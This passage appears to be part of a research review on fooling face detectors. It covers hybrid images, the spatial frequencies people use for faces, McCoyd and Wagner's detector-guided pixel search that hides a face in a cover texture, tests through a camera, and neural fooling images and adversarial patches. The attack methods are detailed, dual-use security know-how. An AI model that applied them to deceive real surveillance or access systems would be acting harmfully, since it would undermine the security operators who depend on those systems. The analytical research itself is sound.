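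Masking of this kind cannot fully explain why the coarse face in a good hybrid disappears from close up, because the two faces mostly occupy different bands. Oliva and colleagues attribute the rest to perceptual grouping, in which people join separate blobs and edges into objects. If a fine edge runs along the border of a coarse blob, the viewer takes the blob for shading on the fine object. In one example, they laid a fine tiger's face over a coarse cheetah's. With the heads, eyes and mouths lined up, the cheetah is hard to see from close up. In another, the top of a coarse elephant lines up with the horizon of the fine scene, which makes the elephant less noticeable.

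Parts of the two pictures that do not line up tend to look like noise, and viewers who have settled on one picture find it almost impossible to switch to the other at will. Color can strengthen the effect. When Oliva and colleagues colored only the fine picture of a bicycle, the coarse motorcycle behind it looked like shadows.

A coarse picture with symmetry or repetition is harder to hide, because it forms a strong group of its own and stays visible from close up unless the fine picture groups equally well. A face seen from the front is nearly symmetric, so it is hard to hide in granite or sand, which have no comparable structure.

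Oliva and colleagues illustrate these rules with example pictures but did not measure how observers responded to them. Brady and Oliva offer some indirect support. When 14 people walked away from hybrids of two unrelated scenes, they kept seeing the fine scene for an extra 54 cm, about half as far as participants who had looked at faces, though the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). They suggest that the parts of two different scenes overlap less than those of two photographs of one person, which makes the coarse scene harder to ignore.

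### The detail people need to notice a face

Whether a cover texture can mask a face depends on the frequencies people use to notice faces. In *Flowers in the Attic*, Cropper, McCauley and colleagues (2020) say that people use about 2 to 8 cycles per image to notice a face that fills the image, and about 8 to 16 to identify it. They take the lower range from a 2009 paper by Dakin and Watt and describe it only as what researchers think, so it is a rough guide.

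More evidence supports the band for identification. Keil, Lapedriza and colleagues (2008), in *Preferred Spatial Frequencies for Human Face Processing*, cite several experiments that place it at 8 to 16 cycles per face, and suggest that people use this band because it is about where faces are easiest to tell apart. They shrank 1,736 photographs of 55 people step by step and computed how statistically distinguishable the photographs of different people were at each size. All three of their measures peaked when the pictures were about 37 pixels wide, or roughly 16 cycles per face.

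Noticing that something is a face should need less detail, and one experiment supports this. In *Distinct spatial scale sensitivities for early categorization of faces and places* (Awasthi, Sowman and colleagues, 2013), people categorized faces faster from content below 8 cycles per face than from content above 25. They categorized places faster from the fine content. But *Rapid and coarse face detection* reports that people who responded quickly detected faces more accurately than houses, and that filtering the pictures by spatial frequency made no significant difference. Coarse content is probably enough for noticing a face, but it may not be why people notice faces so fast.

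These bands are measured in cycles across the face, so a smaller face shifts them to higher frequencies in the image. If a face takes up a third of the picture's width, 2 to 8 cycles per face become 6 to 24 cycles per image.

The lower band also lies within the range of a Viola-Jones detector, so people and this detector notice faces using much the same scale of detail. A cover texture therefore can't hide a face from people alone by removing the band they need, because the detector would lose it too. The texture has to make the same coarse pattern look like something else to a person, or obscure it just enough that people miss the face but the detector still finds it.

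### Faces in noise

Cropper and colleagues measured how well people notice a face that noise nearly hides. They placed photographs of two faces in noise that, like natural scenes, has more contrast at coarse scales than at fine ones. They then replaced 44% to 50% of the pixels with pixels from a second picture of pure noise, and filtered the result to keep mainly detail near 6.3 cycles per face. Each picture appeared for 180 milliseconds to the left or right of where participants were looking. Half the pictures contained no face.

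The measure of success, d′, is the rate of correct "yes" answers minus the rate of false ones, with both rates first converted to units of standard deviation. A d′ of 0 means pure guessing. The 26 students averaged 0.28 for faces, which is about 56% correct for someone with no bias towards yes or no. Orchids in a similar kind of noise gave 0.79, or about 65%, but there was less of it, so the comparison does not show that flowers are easier to find.

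Noise at the right scale can thus hide a face almost completely from someone who glimpses it once, briefly, from the corner of the eye. A guard who can look straight at a notebook for several seconds has a much easier task. In the first experiment, students who scored high on a questionnaire about unusual experiences were more inclined to see a face in pure noise (a correlation of 0.56). The link was weaker and not statistically reliable in a second experiment with 29 other students.

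In *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception*, Paras and Webster (2013) studied what makes people see a face where there is none. Faces appeared rarely and indistinctly in unmirrored noise. When Paras and Webster mirrored the noise about a vertical line, eight observers told to look for faces marked more than 1,000. They pointed out eyes in 95% of these faces, a nose in 69% and a mouth in 65%. The eyes were mostly darker than their surroundings. Almost all the faces were upright and lay on the line of symmetry.

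Paras and Webster reversed light and dark on one side of the mirrored pictures to separate the two cues. The shapes still matched across the middle, but a dark spot on the left now faced a bright spot on the right. Four new observers found faces all over these pictures instead of along the middle, again wherever dark regions could serve as eyes. In another version, symmetry in color alone did little to make people see faces when the brightness was random.

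Two dark spots do not make a convincing face, though. Six observers rated noise with two added spots as far less face-like than realistic computer-made faces. The spots also did not produce the electrical brain response and eye movements that real faces typically produce. People may accept such a pattern as a face when they are searching for one, but not when they glance at a notebook cover.

### Which covers should hide a face

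The first prediction is that a cover should mask a face best if its contrast falls between 2 and 8 cycles per face. One light or dark patch is half a cycle, so the cover's patches should be between a sixteenth and a quarter of the face's width. For a face that fills one of McCoyd and Wagner's pictures, which are 96 pixels wide, the patches should be 6 to 24 pixels wide, as they could be in coarse granite. Sand with grains of one or two pixels has most of its contrast at 24 to 48 cycles per face, which is too fine to mask the face's coarse detail well. Plain white or gray has no contrast and can only make the face fainter.

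The experiments with letters and with Cropper and colleagues' near-threshold faces support the principle, but none compared covers of different grain over the same face, which would test it directly.

The arrangement of the patches should also matter. A good cover would have edges where the face has them, no symmetry, and nothing that leaves a matching pair of dark spots at eye height. A stock photograph of stone would have edges in the right places only by luck, so a cover fitted to the particular face should work better than an even blend. Paras and Webster tested the reverse of the other two conditions and found that symmetry and dark spots make people see faces in noise. We can still only guess whether disrupting these features hides a real face.

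Viola and Jones's detector complicates this because it usually fails when something covers the eyes. An attacker would have to disguise the eyes from people while keeping the region dark on average for the detector. Fine speckle could do both, since rectangle sums don't depend on the order of the pixels inside a rectangle. But stepping back, squinting or shrinking the picture averages neighbouring pixels, much as the rectangle sums do, which removes the speckle and should make the dark eyes visible again.

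Suppose the spoof image covers a notebook 20 cm wide and its speckle has 48 cycles per image. From one metre, the speckle has about 4 cycles per degree and is easy to see. From ten metres, it has about 42 cycles per degree, near the limit of good eyesight, while face detail at 8 cycles per image has about 7 and is still easy to see. A guard ten metres away could therefore notice a face that a colleague one metre away had missed.

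Brady and Oliva's experiments confirm the effect of distance and of shrinking, but only for a choice between two known faces. The evidence for squinting is only a demonstration, in which Oliva and Schyns invite readers to squint, blink or defocus their eyes to find the city behind a highway. The closest example with a texture is also a demonstration, a picture by Oliva and colleagues in which a woman's face turns into a cat's from close up, but both images are faces.

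A cover with coarse patches should resist all three tricks, because the patches remain after blurring, as the face does, but they would also change the sums in the detector's larger rectangles. An attacker therefore has to choose between a fine cover, which mostly doesn't affect the detector but lets people see the face from a distance, and a coarse one, which can hide the face from people at any distance but may also make the detector miss it.

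## Experiments that blend a face into a cover texture

McCoyd and Wagner tried four covers: photographs of granite and sand, plain gray, and plain white. They took the faces from the AT&T Database of Faces, a set of grayscale portraits 112 pixels tall and 92 wide. In Photoshop, they painted over the dark background and the hair in the person's skin tone. They also added a border, bringing each picture to 120 pixels tall and 96 wide, so that slight cropping would do less harm. They judged for themselves whether a face was still visible.

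### Even blending

They began with the weighted average and raised r, the cover's share, until the detector stopped detecting a face. They also noted the share at which they could no longer recognize a face themselves.

| Cover | Detector loses the face above | Authors lose the face at |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 16% | 58% |
| Sand | 8% | 74% |
| Plain gray | 45% | 95% |

As the share of cover texture increased, the detector stopped finding the face before a person did, whichever cover was used. At 30% granite, McCoyd and Wagner could still see the face, but the detector could not find it. A spoof image needs the opposite, a face that the detector finds and a person doesn't see. Blending would instead suit somebody who wants friends, but not this detector, to find the face in a photograph, and 10% sand was enough for that.

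The authors' own thresholds roughly fit what the masking experiments predict. Granite, which usually has the coarser grain, hid the face with the smallest share of the blend. Sand needed a larger share, and gray had to make up nearly the whole picture. But the paper does not give the grain or contrast of either photograph, and a cover with more contrast hides more at the same r, whatever its grain. The detector's thresholds fit less well. Sand disturbed the detector more than granite did, although sand's grain is usually finer and should average out inside the rectangles. Stronger contrast in the sand photograph could explain this.

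The gray result conflicts with the arithmetic of brightness normalization, by which the detector should have kept finding the face well past r = 0.45. A possible cause is a contrast check that runs before the cascade. The copy of OpenCV's detector code in *gr-peach-opencv-project*, by the user "the do", drops any window whose standard deviation is 10 gray levels or less, so normalization cannot help the cascade find a face there.

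Blending with gray multiplies the standard deviation by 1 − r, so the window drops out once

(1 − r) × s(face) = 10.

For this to happen at r = 0.45, the face needs a standard deviation of 10 / 0.55, or about 18 gray levels. That is rather low, but painting over dark hair and a dark background removes a lot of contrast. With a standard deviation of 40, this would not have happened until r = 0.75. McCoyd and Wagner do not report the contrast of their face, and the copied code may differ from the version they ran, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

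*An Analysis of the Viola-Jones Face Detection Algorithm* (Wang, 2014) uses a different limit, skipping only windows whose variance is below 1, which means a standard deviation below 1 gray level. On the same brightness scale, the face from the calculation above would stay over that limit until about r = 0.94, almost exactly where McCoyd and Wagner stopped seeing it. With a plain cover, then, much of the gap between person and detector may come from the programmer's choice of cutoff, and little from the detector's rectangle features.

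Random errors that the texture introduces into the features remain the more likely cause of the results with granite and sand. The cutoff does not explain them, because at r = 0.16 the same face still contributes about 15 gray levels of contrast, and the texture adds its own contrast.

### Changing only some of the pixels

McCoyd and Wagner next replaced a random share r of the pixels with the matching cover pixels. They hoped this would preserve the brightness differences between regions, which the detector uses, and add enough fine noise to confuse a person. For each of the four covers and each r from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, they made 300 random pictures, about 121,000 in total. They ran the detector on all of them and looked at five for each r themselves, starting from pure cover (r = 1) and lowering r until they first recognized a face.

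This failed too, because the detector found no face in the granite and sand pictures, the only ones that hid the face from the authors. But it still found a face in some pictures at r = 29%, whereas with an even blend of granite it had found none above 16%.

Chance can explain the improvement. On average, random replacement has the same effect on a rectangle as blending, because the rectangle's mean brightness becomes r × cover + (1 − r) × face. Each random draw differs slightly from that average, and among 300 draws, a few happen not to replace the pixels that most affect the detector's output.

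A third method changed a random share of the pixels only partly, to a blend with 25%, 50% or 75% cover. Only the 75% blends with granite and sand hid the face from the authors. This follows from the earlier thresholds, because blending every pixel at 50% gives the even 50% blend, in which the authors could see a face with every cover they had tested. With gray, they could still see it at 75%.

Again, the detector failed before people did. But the results had long tails, with a few choices of pixels still working long after most others had failed. Random draws rarely produced such choices, so McCoyd and Wagner used the detector's output to find them.

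### A search that keeps the detector's answer

To prepare a picture for the search, they ran the detector on the portrait, kept the area where it had found the face, and filled the surroundings with cover pixels. This cost little on the detector's side, since it mostly ignores the surroundings. It probably helped on the human side, because it removed the outline of the head. The search then repeats three steps:

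1. Pick a pixel at random and move its brightness halfway to the brightness of the same pixel in the cover.
2. Run the oracle, which checks whether the detector still reports a face.
3. Keep the change if it does, and undo the change if it does not.

The oracle accepts a detection only if the reported box lies within 10% of the original one, so a chance detection elsewhere in the texture does not count. The search ends when the last several attempts have changed nothing. McCoyd and Wagner round each new value to a whole brightness level. With a white cover, a pixel that starts at 95 and passes the check every time goes to 175, 215, 235, 245 and so on towards 255.

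The search keeps only pictures that pass the detector, so success depended on how the pictures looked to the authors. They wrote that the granite, sand and white pictures did not seem to stand out as faces, but did not include gray in that list. They thought the white one was especially good.

McCoyd and Wagner noticed a grid pattern over the face in the spoofs on the other covers and presumed that it came from the detector's rectangles. Shrinking the picture might also produce a grid. If the program uses only some of the pixels when it shrinks a picture, those pixels form a regular grid and contain everything the detector uses. The search could then turn all the pixels between them into cover without affecting detection. They did not test either explanation.

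### Why feedback works where blending fails

An even blend has one adjustable number. Raising it moves the picture in a straight line from the face to the cover, and the detector stopped finding the face well before the authors stopped seeing it. The search can adjust each of 11,520 pixels separately. When changing a pixel makes the detector miss the face, the search undoes the change and tries another pixel, so the picture keeps getting closer to the cover while the detector still finds the face.

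Suppose the rectangle over an eye holds 24 pixels of brightness 60, and the cover is white. If six of the pixels turn white, the average brightness rises from 60 to about 109. Fading all 24 pixels to 109 gives the same average, and therefore the same value for a feature that uses this rectangle. To a person, the evenly faded eye looks paler but keeps its shape, while the other version looks like a patch of dark and white speckle. Unlike an even blend, the search can produce speckle wherever this doesn't change the detector's result.

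The search also helps when the cover is flat. Blending a face evenly with gray reduces contrast throughout the window until it falls below any minimum the program sets. The search can leave some pixels dark while turning others fully white, so the window keeps plenty of contrast.

The search doesn't guarantee that people will stop seeing the face, because it doesn't measure what they see. It assumes that a picture closer to the cover looks less like a face. When there is no cover to approach, feedback from a detector can instead produce a face that people see. Smithsonian Magazine's *Facial Recognition Software Makes Art from Random Noise* describes Phil McCarthy's program Pareidoloop, which starts from random polygons and uses face-detection software to guide its changes. Its pictures gradually come to resemble abstract portraits that people easily recognize as faces.

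Another search against OpenCV's cascades had more mixed results. In *Expression-Based Evolution of Faces*, Machado, Correia and Romero generated pictures from mathematical formulas in the pixel coordinates x and y. They recombined and mutated the more successful pictures in a population of 50 for 100 generations. They did this 30 times for each of three cascades, including the default frontal-face file. All 90 runs found pictures that the detector classified as faces, but the researchers judged that only 14 runs produced anything resembling a face, including 5 of the 30 runs with the default file.

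Pictures that only a Viola-Jones detector takes for a face are therefore not hard to find, even with a search that doesn't try to hide anything. McCoyd and Wagner's search instead aims at a cover chosen in advance and needs only yes-or-no answers from the detector. Machado and colleagues, whose search started from random formulas, considered such answers useless for guidance because they don't show how close a failed picture came to passing. They had to use the detector's internal results, which showed how many stages a picture had passed and by what margin. McCoyd and Wagner could do without these because they started from a real face that the detector already accepted, and the search only had to keep it accepted. The drawback is that the finished picture still contains traces of a face.

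### The version that left a face visible

Before they settled on random changes, McCoyd and Wagner tried to work out systematically which pixels the detector was most sensitive to, so that they could change the others more. A method called gradient descent normally gets this information from the slope of a detector's confidence score, but their detector returned only yes or no, so they had to estimate the sensitivity indirectly.

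They first blended the current picture S evenly with the cover C and used repeated halving to find the largest cover share that the detector still accepted. Stepping back slightly from that limit gave them a picture that any harmful change would push over it. They then took small, overlapping groups of pixels and measured how far each group could move towards the cover before detection failed. The measurements gave every pixel p a tolerance M(p), which is large where the detector is insensitive. Finally they moved the original picture a small step towards the cover:

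T(p) = (1 − ε × M(p)) × S(p) + ε × M(p) × C(p),

where ε is a small constant. They repeated the whole procedure until the picture stopped changing.

The process was slow, and it left only the key features of the face, which anyone could recognize. McCoyd and Wagner suggest that the randomness of their final method hides the face better, and the eye example shows why it might. The map assigns similar tolerances to neighbouring pixels because it is built from overlapping groups of pixels. The cheeks and forehead, where the detector tolerates change, therefore fade into the cover, while the eyes and nose remain as solid shapes. The random search also changes single pixels inside the eyes, which breaks up the solid shapes and keeps only their average darkness.

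The dark eyes should become visible again from farther away, as with any fine speckle, but McCoyd and Wagner do not report viewing their spoof images from different distances.

### From the screen to the camera

In the notebook attack, the detector would receive a camera's view of the spoof image, not the file. To test this, McCoyd and Wagner displayed pictures on a high-resolution tablet inside a low-glare box and filmed them with a fixed webcam. They first enlarged each picture so the browser would show its pixels as crisp squares. The detector missed the face in all the spoof images from the first search.

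That search method makes its results fragile. It keeps changing pixels until the detector would reject almost any further change, so the detector only just accepts the final picture. Photographing the picture changes every pixel at once, so the detector may no longer accept it.

McCoyd and Wagner counted seven ways in which the screen and the camera altered a picture, and they built a software simulation of five.

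| Effect | How they measured it | How they simulated it |
|---|---|---|
| Enlargement | One spoof pixel filled about 4 by 4 camera pixels | Copied each pixel into a block of 4 by 4 |
| Brighter center | Averaged 300 video frames of a plain gray picture | Added the average frame's departures from its own mean |
| Changed contrast | Compared brightness before and after filming | Applied a curve of two straight pieces, with less contrast in dark tones and more in light ones |
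| Blur | Filmed bars one to four pixels wide | Applied a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 0.9 pixels |
| Noise | Subtracted the average frame from single frames | Added random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 gray levels |

They left out barrel distortion, the slight outward bulge that a lens gives to straight lines, because they judged it minor. They also did not model how the spoof image's pixels lined up with the camera's. If the first spoof images depended on exactly which pixels the program used when shrinking them, misalignment could have ruined them even without noise or blur, but this is also untested.

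The new search runs each candidate through the simulation before passing it to the detector. This makes the oracle unreliable, because the simulated noise differs each time and a poor picture sometimes passes by luck. The search tries thousands of changes, most of them harmful, so it eventually keeps a bad one. After that, nearly every further change is also bad, and the search cannot recover.

Repeating the test reduces the role of luck. McCoyd and Wagner tried requiring 2 detections in 3 trials and 4 in 5, but both rules still let the search go wrong. They finally required 10 in 10. If d is the probability that the detector finds the face in one trial, and the trials are independent, each rule accepts a picture with the following probability:

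| True detection rate d | 1 in 1 | At least 2 in 3 | At least 4 in 5 | 10 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.05% | practically 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 92% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 90% |

The rows for 50% and 90% show why the weaker rules failed. A change that lowers the detection rate to 50% passes the 4-in-5 rule about once in five attempts, so a search that makes thousands of attempts will soon accept such a change. Under the 10-in-10 rule, the same change passes about once in a thousand attempts. But even this rule accepts a picture with a 90% detection rate more than a third of the time, so the rate can still fall gradually during a long run.

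McCoyd and Wagner point out another use for repetition. The detector returns only yes or no, but an attacker can treat the share of noisy copies it accepts as a confidence score. Later searches against neural networks also use only the network's decisions, not confidence scores.

### Robustness against concealment

The camera search has a second setting, the shift rate s, which is the fraction of the distance to the cover that a pixel moves in one step. In the first search it was always one half. At s = 0.05, runs were slow and tended to leave a faint shadow of a face. At that rate a pixel needs about 14 accepted steps to get halfway to the cover, so the face fades almost evenly, much as it does in a blend. At 0.9, the search tended to fail quickly. McCoyd and Wagner used 0.7, and a run took a few hours.

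With a white cover, this search produced scattered dots that McCoyd and Wagner thought looked like abstract art. They tested the picture at several points in one run. The detector found the face through the real screen and camera 97% of the time at one point, but only 70% at a later one. McCoyd and Wagner say the faces in these pictures did not stand out to them, but concede that people would notice them more easily than the faces in the first set, which had not worked through the camera.

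The two goals conflict because a picture can survive noise and blur only if it passes the detector's tests with some margin. A wider margin requires darker eyes against brighter cheeks, and people also use that coarse pattern to recognize faces. As the search continues, the picture gets closer to the cover but loses margin, so the fall from 97% to 70% is expected. An attacker has to choose how much margin to give up for a closer match.

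The margin an attacker needs depends on how the system uses its video. If the system reacts to a face in any single frame, a detection rate of 70% is ample, because the chance of at least one detection over five independent frames is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. The actual chance would be lower with a fixed camera, since the alignment and lighting barely change between frames and the frames are therefore not fully independent. An attacker would need more margin against a system that tracks a face across many frames.

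Granite failed in this test because, as with even blending, the detector stopped finding the face while a person could still recognize it. The authors could recognize the face until about 9,000 steps into the run, but the detection rate through the camera fell to zero after 6,000.

The step counts allow a rough estimate of how much granite the picture contained. The picture has 11,520 pixels, so after 6,000 random picks the search has tried each pixel about 0.52 times on average, and many not at all. If the search accepts every step and each step moves a pixel 70% of the way, the average share of the face that remains is

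e^(−0.7 × 6,000 / 11,520) ≈ 0.69.

The picture would then contain at most about 31% granite when the camera stopped detecting the face. By the same calculation, it would contain at most about 42% after 9,000 steps, when the authors could no longer see the face. In an even blend, the detector lost the face at 16% granite, without a camera, and the authors lost it at 58%. Scattered changes seem to have brought the two limits much closer together, but the camera still lost the face first.

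White may have succeeded because it adds no brightness differences of its own. With granite, every accepted step adds a light or dark speck that can shift some feature in the wrong direction, and these errors use up the margin that the camera test requires. But white does not camouflage the face as granite would. Someone looking at the notebook sees a pattern of dots, and the trick works only if they take the dots for decoration.

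McCoyd and Wagner also checked the simulation by running 1,200 pictures from their experiments 100 times each through it and 100 times each through the real screen and camera. The real detection rate was rarely higher than the simulated one and often much lower. The simulation therefore helped to rule out pictures that would fail, but passing 10 simulated trials out of 10 did not ensure success with the camera. The effects they had left out of the simulation may account for some of the difference.

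### How far the human judgments can be trusted

The evidence about the detector is solid because anyone with the same software can check whether it reports a face, and the camera tests were repeated many times. The evidence about people comes only from two authors looking at their own pictures.

The authors knew that every picture contained a face and where it was, which should have made the face easier to see. Similarly, Paras and Webster's observers found faces throughout mirrored noise once they were told to look for them. In this respect the authors were stricter judges than a passing guard would be, and their knowledge may partly explain the high thresholds for even blending.

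Their standard seems to have loosened between the early methods and the two searches. With the early methods, the authors counted a picture as a failure if they could recognize a face in it. For the searches, they report that the faces did not "stand out", which is a weaker standard because a person who looks twice may still see a face that does not stand out. This change of wording could explain part of the contrast between the failed methods and the successful search. Two people's impressions also cannot establish the abstract's stronger claim that "no human would consider" the pictures to be faces.

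In a better test, people who know nothing about the project would view the spoof images mixed with untouched pictures of granite, sand and dots, and say whether each contains a face. Their false alarms on the untouched pictures would show how readily they say yes, as in Cropper and colleagues' experiment. Varying the distance and viewing time would show whether a guard who glances at a notebook answers differently from one who studies it. McCoyd and Wagner report neither distances nor viewing times.

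The sample of pictures is also small. Those for the first search show a single face, and the rates of 97% and 70% come from one run with one cover. The box, tablet and webcam stayed in place, so the rates describe repeated filming under nearly identical conditions. They do not cover someone walking past a camera with the picture tilted, moving, or under changing light.

The reported experiments also don't include a printed picture. The test behind the 97% figure used a tablet screen, although the abstract says that the images fooled the detector after printing and photographing, and The Register's *Top facial recognition algo joins the dots and sees pretend people* (2016) describes printing and scanning. Ink on paper has a different range of brightness from a screen and depends on the light in the room, so the notebook with a printed cover remains a proposal. McCoyd and Wagner also suggest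 a notebook with a flat display in its cover, which would be closer to what they tested.

### One detector, and no identification

All the spoof images target one cascade file and may not work on others. Machado and colleagues found that pictures evolved against either of two other OpenCV cascades did not score highly on the default file, although all three files use the same method. Neural detectors differ much more from these cascades. *Understanding Fake Faces* (2018) finds that false positives from a Viola-Jones detector and a neural one have different characteristics, so a picture built for the first is unlikely to fool the second except by chance.

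In 2015 the artist Adam Harvey designed a textile pattern full of false faces for OpenCV's default frontal-face cascade, to draw the detector away from the wearer's real face. Harvey explains in *HyperFace* that so many systems relied on this one cascade file that a weakness in it affected all of them, but that this no longer holds for neural detectors. Harvey did not test the pattern on any other algorithm.

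Harvey's demonstration also counted boxes that had no overlapping neighbours. McCoyd and Wagner used a stricter test, keeping OpenCV's default for the number of overlapping detections required. *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes this setting as a trade-off between false positives and missed faces.

The search needs only a yes or no from the detector, so in principle it could run against a neural detector without modification. The result might not hide the face from people, however, because the explanation for the search's success depends on rectangle sums, which neural networks do not use. Breaking an eye into speckle might make it unrecognizable to a neural detector as well as to people, and the search would then have to stop while the face was still visible.

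There seems to be no published replication of McCoyd and Wagner's experiments, and no test of their method on a neural face detector. McCoyd's dissertation, *Background and Occlusion Defenses Against Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Patches*, restates the face results in its abstract and then covers defending image classifiers against other attacks. Two projects that attack neural face detectors have the opposite goal. *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) optimizes a patch that stops detectors from finding real faces. *Got My "Invisibility" Patch*, by Ma and colleagues, deals with physical patches that let a face evade a detector whose inner workings the attacker does not know.

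No extension to identification has turned up either. In theory, McCoyd and Wagner's search could handle it if the oracle accepted a change only when the system still matched the picture to the authorized person. The search could start from a photograph of that person, which the system would already match. But the picture would have to preserve what distinguishes one face from another as well as the general pattern of dark eyes and bright cheeks. That would leave fewer pixels free to turn into cover, and the camera test with granite had already run out of them when detection was the only requirement.

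## Experiments that optimize images against neural networks

A search like McCoyd and Wagner's might not be able to hide a face from people while a neural detector still finds it, because neural networks do not use rectangle sums. Most of the evidence comes from neural object classifiers, because researchers have studied attacks on them more than on face detectors.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for pictures that a network would label with high confidence, without starting from a photograph. Their main target was AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "starfish" and "baseball". An evolutionary algorithm kept the highest-scoring picture for each class, made randomly altered copies, and replaced a picture whenever a copy scored higher for that class. Unlike the cover-texture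 search, this method needs the network's confidence score.

When the algorithm changed pixels separately, the pictures looked like television static. The network's median confidence in them was only 22%, although the search found pictures that scored above 99% for 45 classes. When the algorithm evolved formulas that turn a pixel's position into a color, it produced stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. The median rose to 88%, about the same as for real photographs.

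Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to produce recognizable pictures, but judged that people would not name most of the results correctly. Someone who knew the label could often see the reason for it. The "baseball" picture, for example, had red stitching on a white background. In many of the pictures, removing some copies of a repeated element slightly lowered the network's confidence. This suggests that the network relied more on local details than on the arrangement of a whole object.

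"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" suggests that networks confidently label unrecognizable images because training divides the space of all possible pictures into regions, one for each class, while photographs occupy only a tiny part of that space. Most of the "baseball" region therefore contains pictures unlike any photograph of a baseball, and nothing in the training lowers the network's confidence there. The same argument applies to face detectors, but they may be harder to fool because they learn from many examples of background, whereas AlexNet had no class for pictures of nothing in particular.

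Nguyen and colleagues added such a class, filled it with fooling images and retrained the networks. The photograph classifier's median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88% to 12%. But it also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures, which people had bred from similar formulas, into the fooling class. It had evidently learned to recognize the style of the formulas rather than to tell meaningful pictures from meaningless ones. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, even 15 rounds of retraining did not help.

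They also warned that if a security camera accepted white noise as a face, people nearby might not realize that anyone was attacking the system.

### Can people read fooling images?

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, doubted that these pictures were unreadable. They showed 48 of them to 200 people, who guessed which of two labels the network had chosen. The wrong label came from another picture in the set. People picked the network's label 74% of the time, where chance was 50%. In a later version, people saw all 48 labels and said what each picture was. Zhou and Firestone reported that 90% of the participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

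That last figure overstates how often people agreed with the network. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that a person counted as agreeing after only two matches in 48. By that standard, 45% of people choosing labels blindfolded would also have counted as agreeing. On average, people chose the network's label for about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% expected by chance.

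Dujmović and colleagues then made the wrong labels harder to rule out. For example, the network classified a picture of a glowing orange curve as a volcano, and they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. Agreement was 28.5% with labels chosen this way, barely above the 25% expected by chance with four options, compared with 49.8% with random alternatives. A few pictures, such as one of a chain-link fence, showed the object, but for most of the others people seem to have guessed from color or shape.

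Even 28.5% may overstate the perceptual agreement between people and networks, because participants could not answer "nothing". Someone can choose "volcano" over "table lamp" without noticing a volcano. A guard who sees a patterned notebook has no list to choose from and no prompt to look for a face.

### A walk along the decision boundary

The closest relative of the cover-texture search is the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, designed for systems that reveal only their final answer. It starts from a picture that already gets the wanted label and moves it towards a chosen target picture. Each round has two parts:

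1. Change all the pixels slightly at random, without changing the picture's overall distance from the target. Undo the change if the label is lost.
2. If the label survives, move a little closer to the target, and keep that move only if the label survives again.

A straight line from the starting picture to the target soon reaches the decision boundary, where the label changes, just as a detector soon stops finding a face that is blended evenly into granite. The sideways steps let the search move along the boundary and find places where it is closer to the target. The attack also adjusts its step size. If about half of the sideways steps keep the label, the boundary is nearly flat at that scale. If far fewer do, the attack takes smaller steps.

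The target image has the same role as the cover texture, and the network's label replaces the detector's yes or no. In one example, Brendel and colleagues started with a photograph of a dalmatian and altered it to look more like one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, they could see only a cat, but the network still labelled the image "dalmatian". The difference between what people saw and what the network reported was therefore even sharper than in McCoyd and Wagner's granite example, although in both cases the researchers judged the picture themselves.

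The attack is slow. In the easier task of producing any wrong label, it needed an average of 1.2 million queries per picture before it stopped improving. It also caused a commercial celebrity-recognition service to report the wrong name or none. Most of those pictures needed larger changes than those used against research networks, and some showed slight noise.

In principle, the attack could start from a face and move toward granite, using a neural face detector as the test. Brendel and colleagues say that any yes-or-no test works, provided the attacker has one picture that passes. They did not try a face detector, and their success with a cat does not show how close to granite such a search could get. The resulting image would probably fail when shown to a camera, as McCoyd and Wagner's first spoof images did, because it too would lie right beside the detector's decision boundary.

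### Patches that came to look like faces

The most detailed experiment on neural face detectors had the opposite goal of stopping them from finding real faces. In *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, Yang, Wei and colleagues looked for one square patch that would hide any face they pasted it on. The patch was usually placed near the top of the face's bounding box. It was half as wide as the face, so it covered about a quarter of the box.

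They kept the detector fixed and adjusted only the patch, using their full knowledge of the network. For every anchor box that closely overlapped a real face, they took the detector's score S and maximized the average of

−log S.

This value is about 0.01 when the score is 0.99 and 4.6 when the score is 0.01, so maximizing it lowers the scores of real faces. The formula does not reward any particular appearance.

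Even so, the patch came to look like a face, whether it started as random noise, a lemon, a parachute or a photograph of a face. The result was similar with three other detector designs and with patches of other sizes or in other positions. The detector also classified the patches as faces, often with higher scores than it gave the real faces.

The table shows the results on the easiest test photographs. Recall is the share of real faces that the detector found, and precision is the share of its detections that were real faces. The starting recall is low because Yang and colleagues counted only detections with a score above 0.99.

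| Patch on each face | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 99.0% |
| Random noise, not optimized | 54.9% | 99.1% |
| Photographs of faces, not optimized (three tried) | 30.2% to 39.5% | 51.8% to 98.4% |
| Optimized from random noise | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Optimized to hide the real face and the patch | 20.6% | 98.2% |

Covering part of a face with anything makes it harder to detect, and noise alone lowered recall by 18.5 points. Yang and colleagues write that pasting on a photograph of a face caused no significant drop in recall, but recall fell by about half in their own figures. Optimized patches lowered recall much more, so looking like a face cannot be the only reason they worked.

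They suggest that the patch looks this way because it has to lower the scores of many candidate boxes at once. Another possible reason is how the detector learned to place its boxes. In training, an anchor counted as background if its overlap with a face (the shared area divided by the area the two boxes cover together) was below 0.4. If the patch looks like a small face, a box around the whole real face overlaps it by only about 0.25, so the detector should give that larger box a low score. This would also explain why pasted faces lowered recall more than noise did, but nobody seems to have tested it.

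A face-like patch is useless to somebody who wants the software to report no face at all, so Yang and colleagues changed the formula to also lower the score of any box on the patch itself. They said the new patches did not look like faces to people and the detector did not report them as faces. But the new patches hid fewer real faces. With the best of them, the detector still found about one real face in five, compared with one in 37 for the face-like patch.

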